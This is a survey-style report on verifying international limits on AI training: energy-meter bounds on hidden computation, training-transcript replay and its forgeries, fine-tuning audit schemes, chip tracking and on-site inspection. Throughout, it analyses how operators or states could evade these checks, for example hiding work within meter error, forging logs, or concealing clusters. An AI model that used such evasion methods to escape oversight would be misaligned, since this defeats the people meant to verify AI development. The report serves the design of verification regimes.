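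On an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The number format made the most difference, with the most energy-intensive format using 13.5 times as much energy as the least. The data also mattered, because a circuit uses more energy when more bits flip from one number to the next. Multiplying zeros took about half as much energy as multiplying demanding data. Even if the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation could have taken between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The overhead ranged from 59.8 to 101.0 watts.

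Suppose an operator declares work that takes up 40% of an A100's capacity. The chip can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the declared work amounts to 124.8 trillion. One trillion operations a second at one picojoule each draws one watt, which makes the arithmetic easy:

1. An honest operator with demanding data and high overhead would draw $101.0+2.19\times124.8=374.3$ watts, so the verifier has to accept readings up to that level.
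2. A cheater might do the declared work for as little as $59.8+1.10\times124.8=197.1$ watts.
3. The cheater can spend the remaining 177.2 watts on hidden work. The cheapest hidden operations, 8-bit arithmetic on zeros, cost 0.51 picojoules each, so there is enough power for about 350 trillion a second.

That is nearly three times the declared work. The chip can also finish it in the available time, because 60% of its capacity is free and it does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit.

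Kimpson and colleagues express the limit as $\beta$, the hidden work divided by the chip's full capacity for the declared kind of arithmetic. If the declared work takes up a share $h$ of that capacity,

$$\beta(h)=\min\left[\frac{(r_{\text{hi}}-r_{\text{lo}})\,h}{r_{\text{cov}}}+\frac{\Delta P_0}{r_{\text{cov}}F_{\max}},\ \gamma(1-h)\right].$$

The first expression is the energy limit. $r_{\text{hi}}$ and $r_{\text{lo}}$ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, $r_{\text{cov}}$ is the lowest energy per hidden operation, $\Delta P_0$ is the width of the overhead range and $F_{\max}$ is the chip's top speed for the declared work. The second is the time limit, where $\gamma$ is how many times faster the hidden kind of arithmetic runs. More declared work lets a cheater hide more energy use but leaves less time for hidden operations. The worst case is $\beta=1.16$, when the declared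 work takes up 42% of the chip.

This is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all use as little energy as possible at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 of a chip's capacity without exceeding the energy of an honest run. The true limit for a verifier with only a meter and a confirmed number format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

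### What the meter leaves to other checks

This analysis assumes that the meter cannot be forged and that the declared work ran. Without the second assumption, the operator in the example could declare the same job, skip it, and use all the power above the minimum overhead, $374.3-59.8=314.5$ watts, for something else. That is enough for about 617 trillion low-energy operations per second, close to the chip's maximum of 624 trillion, so the meter reading would rule out almost nothing. The verifier needs separate proof that the declared work ran, such as records it can check by replay.

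To support the assumption about the meter, inspectors may have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators as well as tampering with the meter, as Baker and colleagues note. Kimpson and colleagues took their readings from a counter inside the chip, which they could trust because they ran the experiment themselves. A meter on the supply would also count power conversion losses and some of the cooling, making the overhead less certain and the bound looser.

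More information can make the bound much tighter. The conditions in each row of the table also apply to the rows below it. The last column gives the shortest time in which 20,000 A100s could do $10^{25}$ hidden operations, the EU's threshold, calculated by multiplying the one-chip bound by 20,000. This is only a rough guide, because Kimpson and colleagues do not derive a bound for a whole data centre and the operations need not be floating-point ones.

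| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case $\beta$ | Time to reach $10^{25}$ |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work used 16-bit numbers | 1.16 | 16 days |
| Re-running that work shows how much energy it needs | 0.34 | 55 days |
| Hidden work costs as much as a measured piece of a language model | 0.071 | 261 days |
| The overhead is that of a chip already at work | 0.059 | 314 days |

Re-running the work helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, because a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage and therefore more energy per operation. Without the clock speed, $\beta$ stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed, but no method is ready to use.

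The largest improvement after that comes from assuming that the cheater does useful work. Multiplying zeros takes little energy but achieves nothing, so Kimpson and colleagues measured part of a real language model, which used about five times as much energy per operation. This correction is sensible, though they tested only two versions of one model component, and a cheater might find useful work that takes less energy. The declared work also still needs to be re-run. Without the re-run, the formula gives a $\beta$ of about 0.40 even with the higher energy figure, enough to reach $10^{25}$ operations in about a month and a half.

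### Metering a whole data centre

Baker and colleagues describe two alternatives to estimating the number of operations from energy use. A verifier could count the hours chips were active and check whether the declared work should have taken that long. Or it could compare the power pattern of each chip-hour with the pattern it expects from the declared work.

Counting hours needs only a simple meter on each server, but it can make an inefficient operator look dishonest. If the verifier assumes that chips run at 40% of their rated speed and an honest company manages only 30%, a quarter of its chip-hours will be unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such a company become more efficient. Matching patterns would avoid some of these false alarms, but an operator might be able to compress the declared work into fewer hours while preserving its pattern.

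The position of the meters affects the precision of the measurement and the effort it takes. A few standard meters can measure the whole building, but the verifier then has to subtract the power used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors. Measuring each AI chip separately would avoid this, but would require thousands of sensors and possibly a new server design. One sensor per rack is a compromise between these options.

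A building-level meter might be enough to detect one large training run, because thousands of chips change their power draw together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* models a data centre and its meter, and concludes that hiding synchronised training from the meter would be expensive. This result still needs a test on a working cluster. If the test confirms it, a regulator could get useful evidence about a domestic company without putting a probe on every server.

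Baker and colleagues think external sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing. That share may be too large for an agreement between rival states. Even with the tightest bound in the table, 20,000 A100s could do $10^{24}$ hidden operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 31 days.

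## Records of a declared training run

A power meter can limit hidden work only if the verifier already knows that the declared work ran. For a training run, the prover can provide evidence of this by recording the data, the code, and copies of the weights saved during training. Developers already save these copies, called *checkpoints*, so that they can resume after a crash. The verifier repeats a few stretches of the run and compares the results with the prover's checkpoints.

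As with logged answers, replay tests whether the record is accurate but can't show that it is complete.

### From stolen models to treaties

Researchers first wanted such records for ownership disputes. If a company's model leaks, the company may have to prove that it, not the thief, trained the model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a log that only the real trainer would have. The log contains a checkpoint every $k$ steps, a list of the data items used in each step, hashes of those items, and the training settings. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the next $k$ steps, and accepts the result if it is close enough to the following checkpoint. To save computation, the verifier repeats only the stretches in which the weights changed most, because a forger who joins unrelated checkpoints tends to leave a large change in the weights between them.

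The stretches have to be short because rounding differences build up. Jia and colleagues retrained a small image classifier from the same start, with the same data in the same order. Over a single step, the weights of the two copies differed by about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. Over the whole run of 78,000 steps, they differed by about 96% of that distance.

A thief might also train the stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization. The verifier therefore runs a statistical test to check that the starting weights look random. In the experiments, weights stopped looking random after one to seven training steps on average. If a run starts from an existing model, that model needs its own log, and so on back to random weights.

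A year later, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that forgers needed little computation to produce logs that passed these checks. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version of the method without a better theory of how training works. The team included most of the people who had proposed the method.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, applied the idea to laws and treaties. It treats the prover as a covert adversary and calls the record a *training transcript*. Forgery is a bigger problem here. Proof-of-learning only has to withstand forgeries that cost less than training the model, because a thief gains nothing from a more expensive one. A state that has trained a forbidden model can start from the true transcript, and it may be willing to spend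 twice the cost of the run on a false one.

The verifier does have an advantage, because the prover must commit to the transcript before it knows how the verifier will test it. The verifier can therefore keep some of its tests secret. Shavit notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency also keeps some of its methods secret.

### Tying the run to its data

A forger has most room to manoeuvre where the prover chooses the starting weights and the order of the data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, take both choices away by computing them from the data itself:

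1. Before training, the prover hashes every data item $d_1,\dots,d_a$, joins the hashes together, adds a short random number $s_{\text{rand}}$, and hashes the result to get a seed: $s=H(H(d_1)\circ\dots\circ H(d_a)\circ s_{\text{rand}})$.
2. A public random number generator turns this seed into the starting weights and the order of the data.
3. The prover trains and saves a checkpoint at fixed intervals, which divide the run into segments.
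4. The prover hands over the transcript, and the verifier runs a cheap test on every segment.
5. The verifier replays some of the segments, choosing suspicious ones and a random sample of the rest.

If the prover later changes one character in the data, the seed changes, and so does the whole order. A false list of data would therefore produce an order that doesn't match the checkpoints.

The cheap test uses the fact that a model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on than text it has never seen. The advantage then fades as training goes on. Choi and colleagues measure it for an item $d$ and weights $W$ as

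$$M(d,W)=\text{average error on held-out text}-\text{error on }d.$$

In a true transcript, the average $M$ for a segment's data is highest at the checkpoint right after that segment. Invented checkpoints don't show this peak, and if a prover has joined two runs together, the model has no trace of the data from before the join. The test only requires computing the model's predictions on about 1% of the data. The test and recomputing the seed together take 1.3% as much compute as the training run.

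The memorisation test misses data that the prover used but left off the list, because the verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, and secretly added data to one segment. In one case they added 50% more of the same kind of text, and in another they added 5% of computer code. The memorisation test missed both additions, but replay exposed them. The weights also changed unusually much in that segment, which would show a verifier where to look. A prover could hide this jump by skipping some of the declared data, but the memorisation test would probably catch the omission.

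Choi and colleagues present the method as a first proposal and do not prove it secure. They concede that it would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates training data during training and nobody can compute the seed beforehand. This is a large gap, since developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning after the initial training.

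### How many segments to replay

The GPT-2 run had 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000, so it had 18 segments. Suppose the prover secretly used extra data in three of them, and the verifier replays four at random. Of the 3,060 ways to choose four segments, 1,365 miss all three bad ones, so the verifier has only a 55% chance of catching the prover, despite repeating 22% of the training.

More frequent checkpoints help a lot. The table shows what happens if the prover saves one every 100 steps instead, assuming that replay always exposes a bad segment.

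| Segments in the run | Segments with extra data | Segments replayed | Share of training repeated | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3 | 4 | 22% | 55% |
| 180 | 30 | 4 | 2.2% | 52% |
| 180 | 30 | 16 | 8.9% | 95% |
| 180 | 1 | 16 | 8.9% | 8.9% |

In the first three rows, the prover cheats for 3,000 steps. In the last, it cheats for only 100, which random replay will probably miss. The verifier must then use the jump in the weights to find the right segment.

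Frequent checkpoints require more storage. Each one contains the weights and the *optimizer state*, the running averages that the training program uses to scale each correction. With a common optimizer, these take about 12 bytes per parameter, so each GPT-2 checkpoint takes about 1.5 gigabytes. A checkpoint of the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which a company reported to its regulator, would take about 4.8 terabytes, and 180 checkpoints would take about 860 terabytes. They would fit on a few dozen large hard disks, a minor expense for a run that cost $43 million.

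### Three designs from 2026

Much of the newer work deals with *fine-tuning*, further training that adapts a finished model to a customer's needs. The customer often hires a company to do it and wants to know that the company didn't skip part of the work or plant a back door.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) describes AFTUNE, which is for customers of companies that keep their models secret. AFTUNE divides the run by layers as well as by steps, so each block covers a few layers of the model for a few steps. The provider hashes the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the hashes to the customer. When the customer picks a block, a trusted execution environment on the provider's side replays it and reports only the result. The customer never sees the weights, and because each block is small, the whole model doesn't have to fit into the environment's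 protected memory at once.

If a provider has falsified 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten at random has about a 65% chance of detecting it. But a provider that changes 10% of the weights at a single step may affect only one block. In Jin and colleagues' example of an 8-billion-parameter model, a customer that checks half of all blocks has a 50% chance of finding that block.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, June 2026) assumes that the owner of a model hires someone to train it and publishes the full recipe. A committee replays random stretches of the training on ordinary chips. It compares *gradients*, the corrections to the weights before the optimizer scales them, rather than the weights themselves, because scaling can shrink the traces of cheating. It also checks how the differences are distributed, since an average could hide a large change to a few weights. Su and colleagues set the tolerance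 from honest runs on ten types of chip, then built an attack designed to stay within that tolerance. The attack got past proof-of-learning and the memorisation test in at least one setting each, but never past OVIG.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) deals with researchers who make claims about models they trained themselves. A reader might suspect that a model was trained on the questions of a test it did well on. The trainer's machine fingerprints the weights at every step, and a companion program replays random steps and signs the results. A false update that left the fingerprint intact would have to change many weights, which would make it easier for a replay to catch. The trainer does most of the work, and the reader only has to check the finished certificate.

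| | AFTUNE | OVIG | Training Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the data | The customer | The model's owner, who publishes it | The trainer |
| Where the starting weights come from | The provider, which publishes a hash of them | The model's owner, who publishes them | The verifier has a copy |
| What the verifier trusts | A trusted execution environment | Most of the committee, and whoever set the tolerance | A scrambled signing program on the trainer's machine |
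| Attack excluded by assumption | Breaking into that environment | Tampering with the optimizer state | Forging, copying or altering that program |
| Measured cost | 11–28% more training time (14 billion parameters) | 14.3% more computation | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory (2 billion parameters) |

The overhead figures for AFTUNE and OVIG are not quite comparable, because AFTUNE's leaves out the customer's checks and OVIG's leaves out the runs that set the tolerance. Storage also differs a great deal. AFTUNE kept 179 to 304 gigabytes for a two-minute fine-tuning job. Keeping evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut OVIG's storage by a factor of about 2,000.

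The attacks these schemes exclude matter more than their overhead. In AFTUNE, the provider owns the building that houses the trusted execution environment, so it could carry out the physical attacks that chip makers don't claim to stop. The provider also publishes a hash that fixes the starting weights but doesn't show how they were made, so they could already contain a back door. OVIG relies partly on a deposit that the provider forfeits if the committee catches it cheating, which deters a company but would hardly deter a state. Training Witnesses scrambles its signing program, which probably stops most researchers who want a better score, but an intelligence agency would have the staff and time to reverse-engineer it.

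### Checking a hired provider or a rival

A customer that hires a provider already has most of the transcript, because it chose the data and settings and may have chosen the starting model. The provider's main secret is the model's weights, if they aren't public, and replay in a guarded environment can protect those reasonably well against an ordinary customer. The main remaining question is how much computation replay takes. One AFTUNE block takes between 30 seconds and two minutes to replay.

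A state that checks a rival starts without these records. To replay a single segment of the training run, it needs the rival's code, settings and training data, and a checkpoint from the start of the segment. If it obtained a full transcript, it would have the rival's model and the instructions for making the next one. Checking only a sample of segments reduces how much data the prover has to reveal, but it does little to protect the weights, because every checkpoint is a complete model, and one from the last tenth of the run is nearly as good as the final model.

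None of the three designs solves this problem. OVIG publishes everything, and its committee provides no privacy in a dispute. AFTUNE protects the weights but assumes that the verifier supplies the data. Training Witnesses lets the trainer keep more information private, but a state must trust a certificate signed by a program on its rival's own machine.

Shavit proposes a *trusted cluster*, a jointly secured cluster that reports only a pass or fail. The prover first hands over hashes of the transcript and later loads the actual files into the cluster. The cluster can also check things that a customer would already know, such as whether the data contains instructions for cyberattacks.

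Verifying this run takes much more computation than verifying a fine-tuning job. The company's 90-day run on 10,000 chips took 21.6 million chip-hours. Replaying 16 of its 180 segments would take about 1.9 million, or 80 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips. The cluster's chips also have to be similar enough to the prover's to reproduce the segments, and both sides have to agree that nobody has tampered with them.

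Choi and colleagues suggest a way to shrink the cluster. The prover repeats a chosen segment on its own chips and saves more checkpoints, and the verifier then picks among the smaller pieces. One segment of the 90-day run takes 120,000 chip-hours, but with 100 checkpoints inside it, each piece would take 1,200. But a cheating prover could confine the false part to one of the 100 pieces, so the verifier would still need a test that takes little compute to find that piece. Nobody seems to have tried this on a large run.

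### A second run on other chips

Suppose the operator of the 20,000-chip data centre declares the 90-day run on 10,000 of its chips and hands over a true transcript. The verifier could replay all 180 segments without finding a fault, while the other 10,000 chips train a second model just as large. Shavit says that a company's disclosed transcripts wouldn't prove that it hadn't also trained undisclosed models.

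To rule out the second run, the verifier must know how many chips the operator has and what each of them was doing. The transcript covers part of this. Replay confirms how many operations the declared run needed, and at 40% utilisation they account for 900,000 chip-days. The data centre had 1.8 million chip-days available over the same period, so half are unexplained. Baker and colleagues would pair replay with power meters to look for such a gap, though a smaller one could still fall within the meters' margin of error.

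Shavit proposes connecting each chip directly to a transcript. At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's firmware would pause it and copy whatever part of the model's weights was in its memory. The operator would keep the copy, and the chip would store a hash of it where only the firmware can write. The timing has to be random because otherwise the operator could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

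Inspectors later sample chips from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For every hash, the operator must produce the matching weights and a transcript showing how they were trained. Chips used for inference can pass similarly if their weights belong to a declared model. Weights from a secret run have no honest transcript, so a single hash could expose the run.

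Relatively few inspections are needed because a large run leaves copies on so many chips. By Shavit's formula, inspecting about 150 chips a year out of 20,000, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second, gives a 90% chance of catching a run that exceeds a limit of $10^{25}$ operations by at least another $10^{25}$. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast, Shavit calculates that catching runs of about this size would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

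These numbers depend on chips that run only approved firmware and keep an honest log, so the verifier has to trust the chip maker again. The operator would also need transcripts for all of its training runs, even small ones, because a fragment of a model doesn't show how large the run was. Other work, such as climate modelling, produces no weights to copy, and Shavit found no simple way to tell it apart from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee wouldn't cover them.

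It also would not cover chips missing from the register. Shavit proposes tracking new chips from the factory to the buyer, which is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable ones in 2023. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips by then, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to locate some of them.

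## On-site inspection between rival states

Rival states may not agree on any chip maker to trust, so they can't rely on the firmware logs that Shavit's inspectors would read. The prover is a state that may be colluding with its companies. The verifier is another state, which takes none of the operator's claims on trust and wants evidence that its own people can collect on site.

### What inspectors can see

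In the 20,000-chip data centre, inspectors could count the chips, note their types and compare the serial numbers with a register. By tracing cables, they could learn which chips can work together on one model and whether an undeclared line leaves the building. They could also seal the racks, install cameras and sensors, and record everyone who enters. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists similar tasks and adds a search for signs of tampering with the chips.

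Counting the chips sets an upper limit on how much computing the site can do, but that limit is high. If each chip can do $10^{15}$ operations a second, the site could pass the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations in six days at full rated speed. Inspectors who find every chip in place on two visits a month apart can't tell whether the site did so between them.

Inspectors can't tell which program the racks are running by looking at them, and the operator can load an innocuous one before the visit. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors read activity logs on the chips, but they also list doctored logs among the ways to evade an inspection. A hidden flaw in a chip is even harder to find. An Nvidia H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and an inspector who takes one chip apart learns little for certain about the chip beside it.

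Cankaya designs his system around these limits. He sorts the contents of a data centre into three lists:

| How the verifier treats it | What is on the list |
|---|---|
| Watches continuously | People who enter or leave, and the devices they handle; the outer perimeter; the cabling of the verifier's sensors and network taps; suspicious radio or sound from the servers |
| Inspects at random | Analogue parts that the system depends on; whether the verifier's sensors behave as specified; who made each device; any seals |
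| Never trusts, even after inspection | Any chip that processes information, unless the state relying on it made and assembled it at home; any software, unless that state wrote it or a mathematical proof covers it |

The second list works because an engineer can measure a simple analogue part and understand what it does. The third list contains nearly everything that matters for AI, because China would have to put every Nvidia chip on it and the United States every Huawei chip. Inspectors therefore check that nobody rewires the machines or detaches the monitoring devices that each side has built for itself, rather than trying to certify the AI chips.

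Cankaya doesn't think seals and tamper-proof casings can replace guards and cameras in the foreseeable future, because nobody knows everything a rival intelligence service can do. He also warns that a prover could build a copy of the whole installation, practise attacks on it in secret, and then attempt only those that had worked reliably. The prover would still have to get past every layer at once.

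### Access rights in arms control

States have let foreign inspectors into some of their most secret sites before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents MIRI's draft treaty, which contains the strict threshold of $10^{24}$ operations, and compares its articles with earlier agreements. Those agreements gave inspectors specific and often narrow rights.

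| Agreement | Where inspectors could go | What they could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Declared nuclear sites, and in many states also places that might hold undeclared material | Check seals, run cameras and sensors, interview operators |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | The perimeter and gates of certain former missile factories | Weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile |
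| New START, 2010 | Bases and other agreed sites, up to 18 times a year | Count the warheads on a missile or bomber, confirm that a weapon system had been converted or eliminated |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any site in a member state, on another member's request | Settle questions about a possible breach |

The IAEA monitors over 700 declared facilities with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Each seal has its own identifier and shows if someone has opened it, so inspectors can tell without looking inside that a container has stayed shut since their last visit. A sealed rack would give the same assurance about chips that are supposed to be switched off.

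Counting worked well for New START because the treaty limited the number of warheads. An AI agreement would mostly limit what chips compute, so counting them is only a first step. The INF arrangement would be even weaker in a data centre. Guards at the gate could stop the operator from trucking chips away, but the operator could train a forbidden model inside without moving anything large through the gate.

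Access also lasts only as long as both sides want it. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### A yes-or-no answer about a warhead

Arms controllers have faced a problem similar to that of secret model weights. An inspector wants to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead, but a detailed reading of its radiation would reveal how the warhead is built. Engineers responded with *information barriers*, devices that take the full reading and display only whether the object passes.

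Brookhaven National Laboratory's CIVET and Sandia National Laboratories' TRIS each gave the inspector a yes-or-no answer. CIVET measured gamma rays with a high-resolution detector and analysed them on a computer with no permanent storage, so the secret reading disappeared when the power went off. TRIS compared an object's radiation with a stored recording from an item that both sides had accepted as genuine.

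An information barrier shows the inspector a yes or no answer but hides the reading behind it. The answer is worthless if the host has rigged the device to show yes every time, while the host risks the inspector having rigged it to store the reading. Both sides therefore have to trust the same electronics. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on prototypes from 1996 to 2002 but never put them into service. Britain and Norway later built an information barrier from simple parts.

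In 2019, the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser presented a detector for inspecting warheads, based on the 6502, a processor from 1975. The chip's designers could not have planned to cheat in an inspection decades later, and its roughly 3,500 transistors are few enough to check under a microscope. The detector works, but no treaty has yet relied on such a device to identify a warhead.

The idea applies to AI more easily than the hardware does. The trusted clusters in Shavit's and Baker's proposals would also take in secrets and output a verdict, but they have to run large models, which a 1975 processor can't do. This is probably why Cankaya gives up on finding a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya instead proposes that each side build its own simple processors for the security-critical steps and that the two sides compare the results.

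### How much access the proposals assume

Wasil and colleagues list several possible inspection rights. Inspectors could visit a site periodically, stay there permanently, or arrive at short notice if something raises suspicion. They could also visit AI developers to review code and interview staff. The paper is an early survey and doesn't establish how much access would be enough.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a verification scheme that starts with a declaration of every data centre that houses AI chips. Inspectors count the chips and later return to check that a random sample is still there. If they visit too rarely to notice chips being removed, cameras and perimeter controls are used as well. All this is possible with present technology. Finding out what the chips compute would require further measures, such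 as replaying computations in a jointly trusted data centre or getting temporary access to code. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful overall because physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the harsher assumptions that a large model can be trained across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that a treaty may have to cover even military and intelligence computing. It concludes that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. The proposed scheme would need purpose-built monitoring hardware at each site and a jointly verified data centre that processes secrets without revealing them.

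MIRI's draft treaty relies more on people and could start sooner. States must declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and accept continuous monitoring there, which may include resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator already keeps two such inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. A training run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations can't begin until on-site American and Chinese inspectors have both approved it in writing. If nobody can verify what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off. This is a sensible fallback because an inspector can confirm that a machine has no power without trusting its software.

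The draft makes an exception for sensitive facilities, where foreign inspectors may get less physical access and automated methods do more of the verification. Scher and colleagues include it because armies and intelligence agencies would otherwise refuse. But a state planning a secret training run would probably choose such a facility, and the automated methods still need development.

The draft provides for *challenge inspections* of undeclared sites. A state that suspects a breach can request one, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. Before it opens, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The host therefore has little chance to remove thousands of chips but plenty of time to erase files. This makes challenge inspections good at finding chips that should not be there but poor at showing what they were used for.

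Each inspection needs the consensus of an executive council that initially has two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft is modelled, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, and the accused state has no vote. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. If a state vetoed an inspection, the other could treat the veto as a sign of guilt, but inspectors would still have no access to the site.

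The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If intelligence agencies had 100 equally suspicious sites and one held a secret cluster, inspectors would have a 20% chance of finding it in 20 visits, so the agencies have to narrow down the list first.

### Data centres that nobody declared

Inspectors who visit only declared sites will not find an undeclared cluster. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more promising than searching for secret buildings. Only a few factories make suitable chips, as Shavit also noted, whereas the world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of them without AI chips. If a model can be trained across several sites, a cheater also doesn't need one conspicuous building.

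To track chips, inspectors at the factories record how many are produced, and every chip must be accounted for in a register until someone certifies that it has been destroyed. Wasil and colleagues add a check on the factories' lithography machines, which print the circuits, because the number of machines limits how many chips a factory can make.

The chip register would be incomplete from the start, because nobody kept a central record of the chips that companies have already sold. If it covered 4 million chips and were wrong by 1%, 40,000 could be missing. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. Nobody knows where all of them are, and even if the Chinese government did, it might not disclose their locations. China would have similar doubts about the United States, where most of the leading chip designers are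 based.

A chip could in principle prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. No reply can travel faster than light, so a quick one shows the chip is near the server. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart expect secure versions to take at least two years.

A foreign state can also look for the building that houses a hidden cluster. The table shows how quickly such a cluster of H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ operations and how Scher and colleagues rate four ways to detect it. The times assume the chips run 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed.

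| H100s | Time to $10^{24}$ | Satellites and aircraft | Electricity data | Sales and shipping records | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unreliable | No use | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | No use | No use | Very useful | Very useful |
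| 16 | 2 years | No use | No use | Very useful | Very useful |

These ratings are judgments, and those in the sales records column look too favorable. Scher and colleagues rate the same method as unreliable at 100 chips or fewer even for domestic authorities, who can see complete records. A foreign state with only samples of the records seems unlikely to do better. Scher and colleagues also concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

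Estimates also differ for large sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s. A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart thought that searching for data centres might work above about 50,000 chips, but would still be less reliable than tracking the chips. Neither figure comes from a test in which one team hid a data centre and another looked for it.

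Satellites detect a large site by its cooling equipment, substations, power lines and heat. An operator could put the site underground, pump its heat into a lake or sea, or build it inside a power plant so that it draws nothing from the public grid. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts, less than 1% of the output of a large power station. Customs and bank records can reveal unusual purchases, but Wasil and colleagues note that shell companies can disguise the buyer, and a state that makes its own chips doesn't need to import any.

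A thousand hidden chips are probably the bigger worry. They could reach the limit in 12 days, and satellites can't reliably find them. Even by the lowest estimate of smuggled H100s, gathering 1% of them in one place would provide enough chips.

Even the clusters the draft leaves unmonitored may be too large. Sixteen H100s would take two years to train a new model up to the limit of $10^{24}$, which Scher and colleagues consider somewhat impractical. But the draft sets a lower limit, $10^{23}$, for further training of models that predate the agreement. The same 16 chips could reach that in 73 days without appearing on any register.

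### Insiders and interviews

The remaining evidence has to come from people. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, technicians and researchers, any of whom might report it. Suppose each has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others. With 200 people involved, the chance that at least one reports it is $1-0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. With 20 people, it is about 18%.

A state would try to prevent whistleblowing by choosing loyal people and watching them. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. But these programmes are among the few verification methods that need no new technology.

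The draft treaty would forbid retaliation, cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent reporting, and oblige states to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Rewards could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who exposed misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. Scher and colleagues recognise that the accused government may regard such a reward as a bribe to commit treason.

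Someone who is afraid to contact a foreign inspector might speak in a routine interview, because everyone takes part and attending doesn't mark anyone as an informer. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews partly because a government could block other ways of reporting. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Interviewing that many people is manageable.

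However, the draft allows the researcher's own state to supervise the interview, supposedly to prevent misconduct. A researcher who knows about a secret project is unlikely to mention it with an official from their own government in the room. Private interviews would be much more useful, but they would give a foreign intelligence service time alone with a country's best AI researchers.

Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection could make interviews more revealing, but that governments could abuse it. A state can conduct ordinary espionage without permission, but it may struggle to convince others of what it finds, since showing the evidence could expose the source.

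### Inspectors as spies

The prover can object, with good reason, that inspection can be used for espionage. *The Washington Post* reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the UN arms inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. In a data centre, an inspector might steal model weights worth billions of dollars or find out where a cyberattack would do the most damage.

One reply is to limit what inspectors can take away. The draft treaty bars them from removing storage devices or data from a training site. Cankaya's radio and sound sensors would send the verifier only an alarm, and the prover could test them too. The draft also lets a state reject individual members of a challenge team. Cankaya would mix people of different backgrounds so that they watch each other. This makes spying harder for a lone spy, but it helps less if several members work for the same intelligence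 service.

States could also keep other secrets out of the building. The draft asks them to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers. The rule is meant to make chip use easier to verify, but it would also give inspectors less reason to go near systems such as military databases. Separating them is reasonable for new data centres but expensive for existing ones.

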